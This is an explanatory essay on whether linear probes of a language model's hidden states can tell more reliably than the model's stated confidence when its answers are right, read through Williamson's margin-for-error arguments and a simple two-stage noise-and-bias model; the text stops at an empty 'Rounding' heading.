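# Whether Internal Probes Have a Smaller Margin for Error Than a Language Model's Verbal Self-Reports

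## Margins for error, probes and verbal self-reports

Language models give wrong answers in much the same tone as right ones, so people who rely on them want to know which answers to trust. One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers a model computes while it processes a question and returns the probability that the model's answer is right. Another is to ask the model how sure it is, and its reply is called a verbal self-report. Questions that a model gets right only some of the time are harder for both methods than questions it always or never gets right, and the philosopher Timothy Williamson gave a general reason to expect this difficulty.

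### A borderline case

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same obscure question thirty times, such as what year a small town got its railway station, and samples at random so that the answers can vary. Fifteen of the thirty answers are right, a fraction of 0.5. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used this fraction as the ground truth about whether a model knows an answer. The researcher then applies a probe, which returns 0.52, and asks the model for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The model replies 90.

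The probe seems to have done better, but a single reading from each is weak evidence. The probe may return something near 0.5 for most questions, and the model may reply 90 to nearly all of them. Comparing them requires testing how each reading changes between questions the model can answer and questions it cannot, and how close to the boundary between the two each reading stays reliable.

That dividing line is the boundary, the point on a graded scale where a condition stops holding. Researchers have to choose the boundary for knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues normally counted a question as known when more than half of the samples were right, but for a set of school mathematics problems they sometimes lowered the boundary to a quarter, because few problems reached a half. A model whose true rate of success is exactly one half will give between 10 and 20 right answers out of thirty about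 95 per cent of the time, so thirty samples cannot place a borderline question exactly. The margin for error is the distance from the boundary within which a reading is not reliable enough to count as knowledge.

### Why self-knowledge fails near a boundary

Williamson's argument, from his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), concerns conditions that he calls luminous. A condition is luminous if whoever is in it is always in a position to know that they are. Feeling cold seems a good candidate. Williamson imagines someone who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she attends to whether she feels cold, and from one millisecond to the next she notices no change. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets the argument out in a form that comes down to five steps:

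1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. At noon she does not feel cold.
3. Suppose that feeling cold is luminous. Since she is attending to the matter, she then knows that she feels cold at every moment when she does.
4. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
5. By steps 1 and 3 she knows at dawn that she feels cold, so by step 4 she feels cold a millisecond later, so by step 3 she knows it then too, and so on until noon. This contradicts step 2.

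Williamson rejects step 3. He concludes that feeling cold is not luminous and, since a similar argument applies to almost any condition that fades gradually, that hardly any condition is luminous.

Step 4 is the margin-for-error premise, and most of the dispute is about it. It rests on the idea that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that the person could not easily have held it wrongly. A millisecond later, her sensations and confidence are almost the same. If she no longer felt cold by then, that confidence would be misplaced, and her confidence a moment earlier would have been right only by luck. The premise is weaker than the one that drives the paradox of the heap, where small steps that each look harmless lead to an absurd conclusion. As Weatherson (2004) points out in *Luminous Margins*, it leads from knowing to feeling, so its instances do not form a chain until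 luminosity supplies the step from feeling back to knowing.

Safety alone does not establish step 4. Someone who stopped believing they were cold in the same millisecond that they stopped feeling cold would never hold a false belief, so Srinivasan adds the empirical assumption that human beliefs do not switch off so precisely. Weatherson rejects the premise for feelings that are themselves beliefs. If the premise holds, she can still know at dawn that she is cold, and she loses that knowledge only in the last stretch before she stops feeling cold. The length of that stretch depends on how finely she can discriminate.

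The same argument applies to language models, without assuming that they feel anything. Suppose a model states a confidence of 80 both for questions it answers correctly 17 times in 30 and for questions it answers correctly 13 times in 30. If the model counts as knowing an answer only when it is correct more than half the time, someone who takes 80 to mean "the model knows this" will be right about the first group and wrong about the second. Even about the first group, that person has a true belief but not knowledge, because the model also states 80 for questions below the boundary.

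### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer computes a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it to the next layer. This vector is the hidden state at that layer and position. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, so a 20-token question produces 560 hidden states.

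A linear probe turns one such vector into a probability. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, writes it as

$$p(z = 1 \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state and $z$ equals 1 if the model's answer is correct. The vector $\mathbf{w}$ holds one weight for each number in $\mathbf{h}$, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1: a sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12.

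To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions. For each question, the researcher stores the hidden state at one layer and one position and attaches a label, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Logistic regression, a standard fitting method, then finds the weights and the constant that best predict the labels. The model does not change. The researcher then applies the formula to questions not used in the fitting. Kale used 1,800 questions for each subject area, 60 per cent of them for training, and fitted a separate probe at every eighth layer.

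Studies differ in where they take the hidden state, and this affects what a probe can detect. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) takes it after the model has processed the question but before it produces any tokens, and uses it to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Kale takes it at the end of the prompt that asks for a confidence, just before the model states one, which allows an unusually close comparison between the probe and the self-report. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a model would know an answer, but they retrained the whole model along with it, so their classifier is not a probe of an unaltered hidden state.

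### Verbal self-reports and queries

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) obtained verbal self-reports from five Qwen2.5 models in three forms. One prompt called for a whole number from 0 to 100, and another for one of five labels, from "certain" down to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. The expected score for answering is positive only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so one can treat a pass as a report of confidence below that level.

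The three forms put the questions in substantially different orders, so they did not all express the same underlying confidence. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the numbers and the labels correlated at 0.13, the labels and the passes at 0.25, and the numbers and the passes at −0.07. The numbers hardly varied. Of 15,000, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in 26.8 per cent of those cases the model passed when it had the option. A reply of 90 from one of these models, like the reply in the constructed example, therefore carries almost no information. The study covers a single family of small models, and larger ones may be more consistent, but it shows that a stated confidence depends partly on how the request is worded.

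Other prompts assign each label a range of probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten labels, from "No chance" for probabilities of 0 to 0.1 up to "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1, and instructs the model not to give any explanation. The timing of the question also varies. Kale asks once before the model answers, when it can only predict its success, and once afterwards, when it can assess its answer.

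In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) define querying as ranking possible answers by the probability the model gives each one. This differs from both probing and verbal self-report. For example, a model gives a high probability to "yes" as the answer to "Is Sting a police officer?", while a probe on its hidden states favours "no". The question is about Sting, and the model makes no statement about itself. The distinction is less clear when a researcher asks the model whether its own earlier answer is true and records the probability of the option "True", which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). P(True) concerns the model's own answer, but it is still a query because the researcher takes it from the output probabilities rather than from anything the model states.

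### Discrimination and calibration

All these methods produce scores, and a score can be good in two largely independent ways. The first is discrimination, which is how well the score ranks right cases above wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

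Scores are calibrated when they match the proportion of answers that are right, so about 70 per cent of the answers with a score of 0.7 should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the proportion of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. For one set of probe scores, Ghosh and colleagues obtained an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

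Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, and that two scores divide the answers as follows.

| | Score given | Answers | Of which right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.60 | 50 | 30 |
| | 0.40 | 50 | 20 |
| Score B | 0.99 | 50 | 45 |
| | 0.70 | 50 | 5 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is only 0.60 (counting ties as half), a little better than chance. Score B is too high everywhere, with an ECE of about 0.35, but its AUROC is 0.90. Anyone with some labelled examples can correct Score B by replacing 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.70 with 0.10, whereas adjusting Score A's values in this way would not make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

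Ghosh and colleagues found something close to Score A in practice. On 842 test questions, after recalibration, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, compared with 0.068 for sampling agreement, which is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. But stated confidence had only half the resolution, which measures how far a score separates groups with different success rates. In nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, the recalibrated confidence never rose above 0.5. Its ECE was low because it stayed near the average success rate.

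A good AUROC also doesn't show how a reading behaves near a boundary, because AUROC averages over all pairs of answers and most pairs may be easy. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* therefore separates comparisons across questions from comparisons within one question. Across questions, a probe can score well merely by recognising hard questions. This doesn't help when it has to rank a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. The within-question comparison is the relevant one for the railway question, which has fifteen right and fifteen wrong answers.

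### What a reading is about

A reading is right or wrong only relative to a target, and the railway question is borderline for some targets and not for others.

The truth of a statement is one target. If the station opened in 1887, the sentence "The station opened in 1887" is true regardless of what any model computes, and it is not a borderline case.

Probes can also be trained to predict whether the model's answer is correct, as Kale and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues do. Each of the thirty answers to the railway question is plainly right or wrong. Before the model answers, the best possible estimate is 0.5, because chance in the sampling decides the outcome. Afterwards, a perfect reading would be 1 or 0. But training a probe on correctness labels does not guarantee that it picks up correctness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) took questions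 that a model had answered both rightly and wrongly within eight samples, and asked the model to judge its own answers. Lu also fitted readouts of the model's hidden states to correct and incorrect answers. These readouts often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected.

The railway question sits on the boundary itself only when the target is the model's ability to answer across samples. Kadavath and colleagues used this target, measured as the fraction of sampled answers that are correct. They note that a high fraction doesn't always show knowledge, since a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will succeed about three times in four by picking numbers at random. Ghosh and colleagues train their probes on a related target, the disagreement among ten sampled answers, and put the boundary at the median for each model and dataset. A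 model that repeats the same wrong answer ten times counts as consistent on that measure.

A probe or self-report can also target the model's own confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, trained two sets of probes on the same hidden states of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. One set predicted whether the answer was correct, and the other predicted the confidence the model would state. At the line break just after the answer, the second kind of probe accounted for about three quarters of the variation in stated confidence. But stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.71. So it can closely track an internal signal and still predict correctness only modestly well. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would go on to answer or abstain better than it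 predicted whether the answer was right. Williamson's argument may also have less force when the target is confidence. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that the argument is inconclusive for knowledge of one's own beliefs if beliefs consist in degrees of confidence.

A comparison between a probe and a verbal self-report is fair only when both have the same target. If a researcher trains a probe to predict agreement among samples and compares it with the model's stated confidence that its answer is correct, a gap between them may show only that agreement and correctness differ. Kale's probe and the model's stated figure have the same target, the correctness of the model's answer, and Kale scores them on the same test questions. But the comparison is still uneven because the probe was trained on many labelled examples and the model's own output was not, a problem Liu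 and colleagues raise about queries.

For a given model, target and boundary, let $d_H$ be the smallest distance from the boundary beyond which the hidden state allows a reliable reading, and let $d_V$ be the smallest distance beyond which the model's verbal self-report is reliable. The second margin is $d_V - d_H$. Is it greater than zero? If a probe seems to show that it is, does the difference come from putting the state into words or from the labelled examples used to train the probe?

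## Whether a report about a state needs a margin of its own

The case for a second margin comes from an argument against the KK principle (each K stands for "knows"), which says that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. If the principle is true, people can know about their own knowledge right up to the point where the knowledge itself gives out. Williamson argues that it is false, because knowing that one knows takes a margin on top of the one that knowing takes. His reasoning has three premises:

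1. A person knows that a condition holds only if it holds in every close case, meaning every situation too similar to the actual one for the person to tell the two apart.
2. Knowing that one knows obeys the same rule, so the person must have the knowledge in every close case.
3. Small differences add up, so a case close to a close case may not be close to the actual one.

For someone to know that they know, the condition must therefore also hold in the cases close to close cases, which are further from the actual case.

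### Mr Magoo and the tree

Dutant's *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection* describes Williamson's example of Mr Magoo, who has imperfect eyesight and wonders how tall a tree is. The tree is 100 inches tall, heights come in whole inches, and Magoo's estimates can be wrong by an inch either way. He cannot know that the tree is taller than 99 inches, because a 99-inch tree could easily have looked the same to him. He can know that it is taller than 98 inches. But he does not know that he knows this, because for all he can tell the tree is 99 inches tall, and if it were, he would not know that it was taller than 98.

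The general rule takes two steps to derive. Let $x$ be the height of the tree, $m$ the margin, and $C$ the condition that the tree is taller than $b$. In Williamson's model, Magoo knows $C$ when every tree within $m$ of the actual height is taller than $b$. The shortest of these trees has height $x - m$, so he needs $x > b + m$. To know that he knows, he must know $C$ at all those heights too, including $x - m$. He therefore needs $x - m > b + m$, which is the same as $x > b + 2m$. Each further level adds another $m$:

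$$KC:\; x > b + m \qquad KKC:\; x > b + 2m \qquad KKKC:\; x > b + 3m$$

Suppose the tree is 100 inches tall and Magoo's margin for error is one inch. He knows that the tree is taller than 98 inches, and he knows that he knows it is taller than 97 inches. At the third level of knowledge, the bound is only 96 inches.

The first premise and the KK principle together lead to a contradiction. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. Suppose he also knows his margin, so he knows that if he knows the tree is not 0 inches tall, then it is not 1 inch tall. By the KK principle, he knows that he knows it is not 0 inches tall, so he can infer that it is not 1 inch tall. He can repeat the reasoning for 2, 3 and so on until he knows that the tree is not 100 inches tall, which is impossible because the tree is 100 inches tall. As Dutant notes, it is enough for Magoo to know that his margin is at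 least a tenth of an inch, even if he does not know its exact size.

Dutant also lists odd consequences of rejecting the KK principle on these grounds. One is that no possible being, however ideal, could have inexact knowledge of something and know that they know it at every level. Another is that Magoo could have ninety-nine levels of knowledge that a 100-inch tree is not 0 inches tall, but not a hundred, although people can hardly tell such levels apart.

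The contradiction also depends on the fact that nobody can know a falsehood. When De Rizzo runs the same argument for belief, Magoo ends up believing that the tree is not its actual height. People can hold false beliefs, so no contradiction follows. The argument therefore applies to reports of knowledge, such as "I know that the station opened in 1887", but not to reports of opinion, such as "I think it opened in 1887".

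### From the tree to a language model

Williamson and his critics write about people, so their arguments must be extended to apply to language models. Dutant comes closest to doing this when he remarks that one system may have information about the state of another, "whether in the brain or in an artificial system".

Suppose a model counts as knowing an answer when more than half of its sampled answers are right, and its hidden state reflects this success rate to within 0.1. The hidden state then reliably indicates a rate above one half only when the true rate is above 0.6. If the model's verbal self-report reflects the hidden state to within 0.1, the report is reliable only when the true rate is above 0.7. If someone asks the model whether its report can be trusted, the reply, with the same margin, is reliable only above 0.8. These are Magoo's distances with $m = 0.1$.

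In Magoo's case the same margin applies at every level, but that may not hold for a language model. The process that turns a model's hidden state into words may be much more or much less exact than the process that produced the state.

A probe also reads the hidden state imperfectly, so by the same reasoning it needs a margin for error. The argument shows at most that a model must be further from a state's boundary for someone to find out that it is in the state than for it to be in the state. It doesn't show that a verbal self-report needs a larger margin than a probe, because that depends on which of the two reads the state more precisely.

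### Whether the same margin recurs

Dokic and Égré (2007), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, reject the premise that knowing that one knows obeys the same rule as knowing. Magoo's margin comes from judging the tree by eye, which he is no longer doing when he reflects on what he knows. They hold that the argument confuses perceptual with non-perceptual knowledge, and that the KK principle and the margin can both stand if each applies to the right kind. Magoo then sees that the tree is not 0 inches tall and uses his margin to work out that it is not 1 inch tall, but he cannot apply the margin again because he has not seen that it is not 1 inch tall.

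Williamson's defenders can reply that reflective beliefs can be wrong too. In *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Das and Salow give an example in which Magoo's margin is five inches. When he looks at a 100-inch tree, he knows that it is at least 95 inches tall. If the tree had been 98 inches tall, he could easily have made the same judgement and concluded that he knew it. That conclusion would have been false, because he can know only that a 98-inch tree is at least 93 inches tall. The error is in a reflective belief, so treating reflective knowledge as a separate category does not remove it. Das and Salow find it unclear whether Dokic and Égré think that reflective beliefs can be knowledge without being safe, or that they can be safe without a margin.

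Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, stops the reasoning at the same point without dividing knowledge into two kinds. Magoo looks at a clock that shows 12:17 and sees that the minute hand is not at 0. A friend who studies perception tells him that his eyesight has a margin of one minute, so he infers that the hand is not at 1 either. He can't go on to rule out 2, because the friend's information was about what he saw, and he inferred that the hand is not at 1 rather than seeing it.

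Cohen compares this to a class with two teachers. One tells the students there will be no quiz on Monday. The other tells them that if they know from the first teacher that a given day has no quiz, the next day has none. The students can rule out a quiz on Tuesday but not on Wednesday. Both teachers give testimony, so the difference between perception and reflection cannot explain why the students have to stop at Tuesday.

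Cohen considers a reply on Williamson's behalf, that memory, testimony and inference are all fallible, so every state of knowledge has some margin and the reasoning should be able to continue. Cohen answers that it doesn't follow that the margins are all the same. For eyesight, close cases are those in which the hand is a minute away. For knowledge that mixes sight, testimony and inference, it is much harder to say what counts as close. Cohen allows that someone might build a new argument against the KK principle with a different margin at each level, but doubts that it would be as convincing.

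This objection removes the reason to expect distances of $m$, $2m$ and $3m$, but a second margin of some other size is still possible. In a language model, the counterpart of Magoo's observation is the hidden state the model computes while it processes the question. Producing a stated confidence is a further process with its own errors, which Cohen's argument does not rule out.

Dutant offers a rule for the size of the extra margin. On this rule, what Magoo can know depends on his estimate. If he estimates 100 inches, he knows that the tree is not 98 inches tall, because he could not have made that estimate of a 98-inch tree. Whether he knows that he knows this depends on how precisely he can tell what his own estimate is. If he can tell exactly, he needs no extra margin. If he can be wrong by an inch, he might think his estimate is 100 when it is really 99, which would not rule out a 98-inch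 tree. In that case he does not know that he knows. The extra margin is therefore as large as his possible error about his own estimate, and Dutant allows it to differ from level to level or to be zero.

A follower of Williamson would object that this rule is too generous. If the tree is 100 inches tall and Magoo estimates 99, then under Dutant's rule he can know that it is not 101. Yet he could easily have estimated 100, which would not have ruled out 101. Dutant replies that Magoo would then have been in a different state, and that what Magoo knows depends on the state he is actually in.

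Dutant's rule is more useful than Williamson's for comparing probes with self-reports because it applies to both in the same way. Both give a system information about a state, either its own or another system's, and the more exact one has the smaller margin. Whether a probe reading counts as self-knowledge is a separate question.

### Fixed weights and a fixed prompt

Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, denies that inexact knowledge always needs a margin. Williamson's argument works for the tree because the tree could easily have been an inch shorter. Mahtani points out that the argument fails when the quantity is the same in all close cases. To take an example that is not Mahtani's, lead melts at about 327.5 degrees Celsius and could not easily have melted at 326. Someone who has only a rough idea of the figure but believes it is above 327 could not easily have been wrong,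 although the belief leaves almost no margin.

A language model can be run under similar conditions, with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and no random sampling. It should then compute the same hidden states and produce the same report on every run, so a report that is right once is right every time. If reruns are the only close cases, neither the hidden state nor the report needs a margin.

This makes knowledge too easy. A model that replies 90 to every question would count as safely right about each question it can answer, only because it never replies anything else. A defender of Williamson can reply that safety has to cover similar beliefs as well as the same belief. Suppose someone correctly guesses that a large number is prime. That belief could not have been false, since a prime number is prime in every possible case, but the same way of guessing could easily have produced a false belief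 about another number. Das and Salow accept such a refinement. For the model, the close cases would then include other wordings of the question and other questions that produce nearly the same hidden state.

Berker's *Luminosity Regained* shows that the refinement weakens Williamson's own argument about the woman who slowly warms up between dawn and noon. When she stops believing that she feels cold, she starts believing something similar, such as that she feels "coldish". If safety requires only that this similar belief be true, the argument no longer implies that she still feels cold at noon.

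A report still needs a margin when the random sampling is removed, but what the margin is measured against changes. A success rate of 0.6 is a rate across samples. Without sampling, the model gives one answer to each question, so a researcher has to vary something else, such as the wording, to find out how close the model is to the boundary. A margin measured across wordings could be large, since Ghosh and colleagues found that three ways of asking for confidence ranked the same questions quite differently.

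### States that include a belief about themselves

Berker's paper mainly aims to defend luminosity. Some philosophers think that a feeling and the belief that one has it are so closely connected that, for someone who attends carefully, the belief never outlasts the feeling. If so, the belief is not false in any close case, and the person needs no margin. Berker argues that Williamson has to assume that there is no such connection, which is what Williamson's opponents deny. He does not claim to prove that the connection exists.

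Williamson's appeal to confidence is meant to work even if the connection exists, because the woman's confidence hardly changes in the millisecond when the feeling ends. Berker replies with an invented unit of how cold someone feels, the freezon. Over the morning the woman's feeling falls from 50 freezons to −50, and her confidence that she feels cold falls in exact proportion from 1 to 0. She counts as feeling cold above 30 freezons and as believing it above a confidence of 0.8, so both stop at the same moment. By Williamson's standard, her last belief that she feels cold is unreliable, since a moment later she no longer feels cold but her confidence is only slightly below 0.8. Berker finds this absurd, because her confidence could hardly follow her feeling more closely. He compares the case to a warning light that turns red above a set temperature, which people rightly rely on even though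 its colour can't change in an instant.

If, as Srinivasan assumes, beliefs do not switch off so precisely, the margin returns. In De Rizzo's version of the assumption, there is always a possible situation in which the woman has exactly the feeling she will have a millisecond later and still believes that she feels cold. Defenders of a close connection between feeling and belief deny this, and neither argument settles whether the connection exists.

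For language models, what the report is about matters more. Berker accepts that knowledge of the outside temperature needs a margin, because only people's limited ability to detect the temperature ties their beliefs to it. Whether the station opened in 1887 is also an outside matter, so his objection doesn't remove the second margin from a report that an answer is correct. It could remove that margin only from reports about the model's own confidence, and only if stating a confidence is part of having it. Ghosh and colleagues found that three forms of report disagreed with one another, which counts against that condition, at least for the models they tested.

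### Answering the question again

People often find out what they think without examining their minds. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone asked whether they think there will be a third world war considers the same things they would if asked whether there will be one. Das and Salow use a rule of this kind for knowledge: if p, believe that you know that p. For example, a person deciding whether to pack an address book for a holiday runs through all their friends' addresses and concludes that they know them.

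Anyone who applies this rule to something they know reaches a true conclusion. But people can also apply it to something they merely believe, as Magoo does when he concludes that he knows the 98-inch tree is at least 95 inches tall. This possible mistake undermines his correct conclusion about the 100-inch tree only if he would have reached both conclusions in the same way. Das and Salow say he would not, because reasoning from knowledge and reasoning from mere belief are different methods.

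Das and Salow support this with a case of ordinary deduction. A woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that the field contains a sheep or a cow. The sheep had nearly escaped, and if it had escaped, someone would have stopped her from looking and told her falsely that there was a sheep in the field. She would then have drawn the same inference. In the actual case, she still knows that the field contains a sheep or a cow, so inferring this from what she saw must count as a different method from inferring it from the false report. Das and Salow argue that inferences about one's own knowledge should be treated the same way.

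Methods could also be classified by whether the premise comes from sight or from hearsay, which would suit Williamson. The woman's knowledge would then be secure, but Magoo's two judgements would count as one method because both come from sight. Das and Salow accept that this classification would protect deduction and still refute the KK principle. They reject it because mentioning sight doesn't help explain why the woman's conclusion is true, since she would have been just as right if she had known about the sheep in some other way. Their objection depends on a contestable view of explanation. They also concede that an opponent can refuse to treat the two kinds of inference alike, although they think that safety would then not clearly support either side.

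A language model could use the same rule. If asked whether it knows when the station opened, it would produce the year again and then claim to know it. It wouldn't inspect its hidden state, so it wouldn't take a second reading that could be inexact. On Das and Salow's view, answering this way adds no margin for error when the model knows the answer.

The result is much less helpful to someone relying on the model, because they see the same claim whether or not the model knows the answer. Das and Salow note that a person may reliably conclude that they know something when they do, without having a reliable way of finding out whether they know it. A model that applied the rule to everything would claim to know every answer it gave. The models that Ghosh and colleagues tested came close to this, with stated confidences of 90 or higher in most cases.

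The model could do better by comparing the new answer with the old one. Suppose it answers correctly with probability $p$ each time, the two answers are independent, and wrong answers never match. If the model claims to know only when its two answers agree, it makes the claim with probability $p^2$. At a success rate of 0.6, which is above the boundary of one half, it makes the claim only 36 per cent of the time. To make the claim 90 per cent of the time, it needs a success rate of about 0.95. So re-answering can add a large margin when the answers vary. Without random sampling, the same prompt gives the same answer, so the comparison provides no information.

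### Feelings of certainty

Besides going over the question again, people also rely on feeling sure or unsure. Dokic (2014), in *Feelings of (un)Certainty and Margins for Error*, proposes that these feelings indicate whether a judgement has left a margin for error. He discusses experiments by the psychologist David Smith in which people and animals classified visual patterns as dense or sparse. In one version, they could also press a third key to skip to the next pattern. People and rhesus monkeys used this key to reduce their errors, and the people said they pressed it when they felt uncertain.

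Dokic explains this with two mechanisms. One classifies the pattern. The other monitors how well the classification is going, perhaps by tracking how stable the response is, and doesn't use the content of what the person sees. Two patterns may both look dense, yet only the one further from the boundary produces a feeling of certainty. Strong certainty indicates a greater distance from the boundary, so in Williamson's terms it should go with several levels of knowing that one knows. Dokic presents much of this as speculation and notes that psychologists can easily produce false feelings of knowing.

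On this account, certainty can start later than knowledge, because the monitor may give no signal when a judgement is safe. Dokic also suggests that a person may be unsure whether they feel certain, which would add another zone of doubt before they report the feeling.

A probe trained to predict correctness does roughly the same job as Dokic's monitor, but from outside the system. If a model has an internal monitor, its stated confidence would be the monitor's output in words. Its highest stated confidences should then be reliable, and they should be rare close to the boundary. A model that states a confidence of 90 for nearly everything either has no such monitor or does not use it when stating its confidence.

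### What each view predicts about probes and reports

The table extends each view to language models. In every row the probe and the report have the same target.

| View | Second margin for a verbal self-report | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Williamson | Yes, at every level | Reports fail on questions where the hidden state is still reliable, and reports about reports fail further out |
| Dokic and Égré | None carried over from the first margin | Reports are reliable wherever the hidden state is |
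| Cohen | Possible, but with no fixed relation to the first | The gap changes with the process that produces the report |
| Dutant | As large as the error in reading the state | The more exact of the probe and the report works closer to the boundary |
| Mahtani | None where nothing relevant varies | Repeated runs show no gap, though changes of wording may |
| Berker | None for states that include a belief about themselves | Reports of confidence may match a probe for confidence, while reports of correctness still need a margin |
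| Das and Salow | None when the model reasons from what it knows | Claims to know are right for known answers but also accompany wrong ones |
| Dokic | Likely, because certainty can start later than knowledge | High confidence is reliable and becomes rare near the boundary |

Cohen, Dutant and Dokic all allow for a gap between probes and reports, so finding one would not by itself confirm Williamson's view. The gap would support him more if it persisted no matter how exactly the report reflected the hidden state. If it shrank as reports became more exact, it would favour Dutant. To find out whether it shrinks, a researcher has to vary the error in the report while holding the error in the hidden state fixed.

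## A two-stage model of state and report

The following illustrative model varies the error in a report while holding the error in the hidden state fixed, which is easy to do on paper. Its numbers don't come from an experiment, and real language models may not work this way.

Let $x$ be a question's distance from the boundary, positive if the model knows the answer and negative if it does not. The hidden state carries $x$ plus a random error $\varepsilon_1$ with standard deviation $s_1$. The verbal self-report starts from the value in the hidden state and adds a constant bias $b$ and a second random error $\varepsilon_2$ with standard deviation $s_2$:

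$$h = x + \varepsilon_1, \qquad r = h + b + \varepsilon_2$$

The model then rounds $r$ to one of the few values it states. The two errors are independent and normally distributed. A reading is on the right side of the boundary if it has the same sign as $x$. The margin for error is the distance from the boundary at which 95 per cent of readings are on the right side.

### Noise

A normal error falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average 5 per cent of the time, so the margin is 1.645 times the total standard deviation. With $s_1 = 1$, the hidden state's margin is 1.645. For a report without bias or rounding, it is

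$$1.645\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$$

The last column of the table gives the figure that would result if the two stages' margins simply added up.

| Report noise $s_2$ | Total standard deviation | Report's margin | Second margin | Sum of separate margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.645 | 0 | 1.645 |
| 0.25 | 1.03 | 1.70 | 0.05 | 2.06 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.06 | 0.41 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.33 | 0.68 | 3.29 |
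| 2 | 2.24 | 3.68 | 2.03 | 4.93 |

If reporting adds an error a quarter as large as the state's error, it barely widens the report's margin of error. Even when the two errors are equal, the report's total margin is only 41 per cent wider than the state's.

The squares appear because independent errors often cancel. The average square of $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ is $s_1^2 + s_2^2$ plus twice the average of their product, which is zero because the product is negative as often as it is positive. Both errors are in their worst 5 per cent at the same time only once in 400 cases. The errors would not be independent if they had a common source. For example, a famous place name might bias the hidden state upward and also push up the stated number. If the two errors always moved together in this way, the standard deviations would add and the margin for $s_2 = 1$ would be 3.29.

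Margins that allow no errors also add. If the state can be wrong by at most $m_1$ and the report by at most $m_2$, a question at any distance below $m_1 + m_2$ can end up on the wrong side, because both errors may take their largest value in the same direction. Williamson's iterated margins add in this way because he requires the condition to hold in every close case. A normally distributed error has no largest value, so under the two-stage model no distance is completely safe and a margin has to allow some rate of error. At a distance of 3.29 with $s_2 = 1$, the report is on the right side 99 per cent of the time. Deciding whether an error with a 1 per cent chance could easily have happened requires an account of knowledge, which the model does not include.

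### Bias

Now let $s_2 = 0.75$ and $b = 1$, so that the report is on average one unit too optimistic. For 95 per cent of reports to be right, a known question must lie at least 1.06 above the boundary and an unknown question at least 3.06 below it. A question one unit below the boundary is reported as known half the time, compared with 21 per cent without the bias.

On the known side, the report now has a smaller margin than the hidden state it comes from, 1.06 against 1.645. The report contains no more information than before, because its two margins still average 2.06. A larger bias would eliminate the margin on the known side, as when a model replies 90 to every question. So a test that uses only questions the model can answer will make an overconfident report look better than the state behind it.

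Some labelled examples are enough to correct a bias, but noise differs from question to question, so nobody can subtract it.

Curves fitted to a model's answers can separate noise from bias. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images, pictures of two circles, one above the other, and asked which was larger. They plotted how often it chose the lower circle against the true difference in size. Noise makes such a curve less steep, and bias moves its midpoint. The midpoint was well away from equality. On the fitted curve, the model chooses the lower of two equal circles only about 12.5 per cent of the time. By the same curve, the lower circle has to be about 15 per cent wider for the model to choose it 95 per cent of the time, while the upper one has to be only about 3 per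 cent wider.

In the same study, the model had to say from memory which of two cities has more people. It chose correctly for 61.8 per cent of 50,000 pairs and tended to prefer whichever city the prompt listed as option A. If the fitted curve holds far from its midpoint, the model would choose correctly 95 per cent of the time when city A has about 5.6 times the population of city B, or when city B has about 17 times the population of city A. These margins are for answers, not verbal self-reports, but the same method would work for reports.

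These models give identical outputs for identical inputs, so the noise comes from differences between questions at the same distance, such as the exact position of the circles or how much the model has learned about each city. If other questions at the same distance count as close cases, the error $\varepsilon_1$ varies across them.

### Rounding

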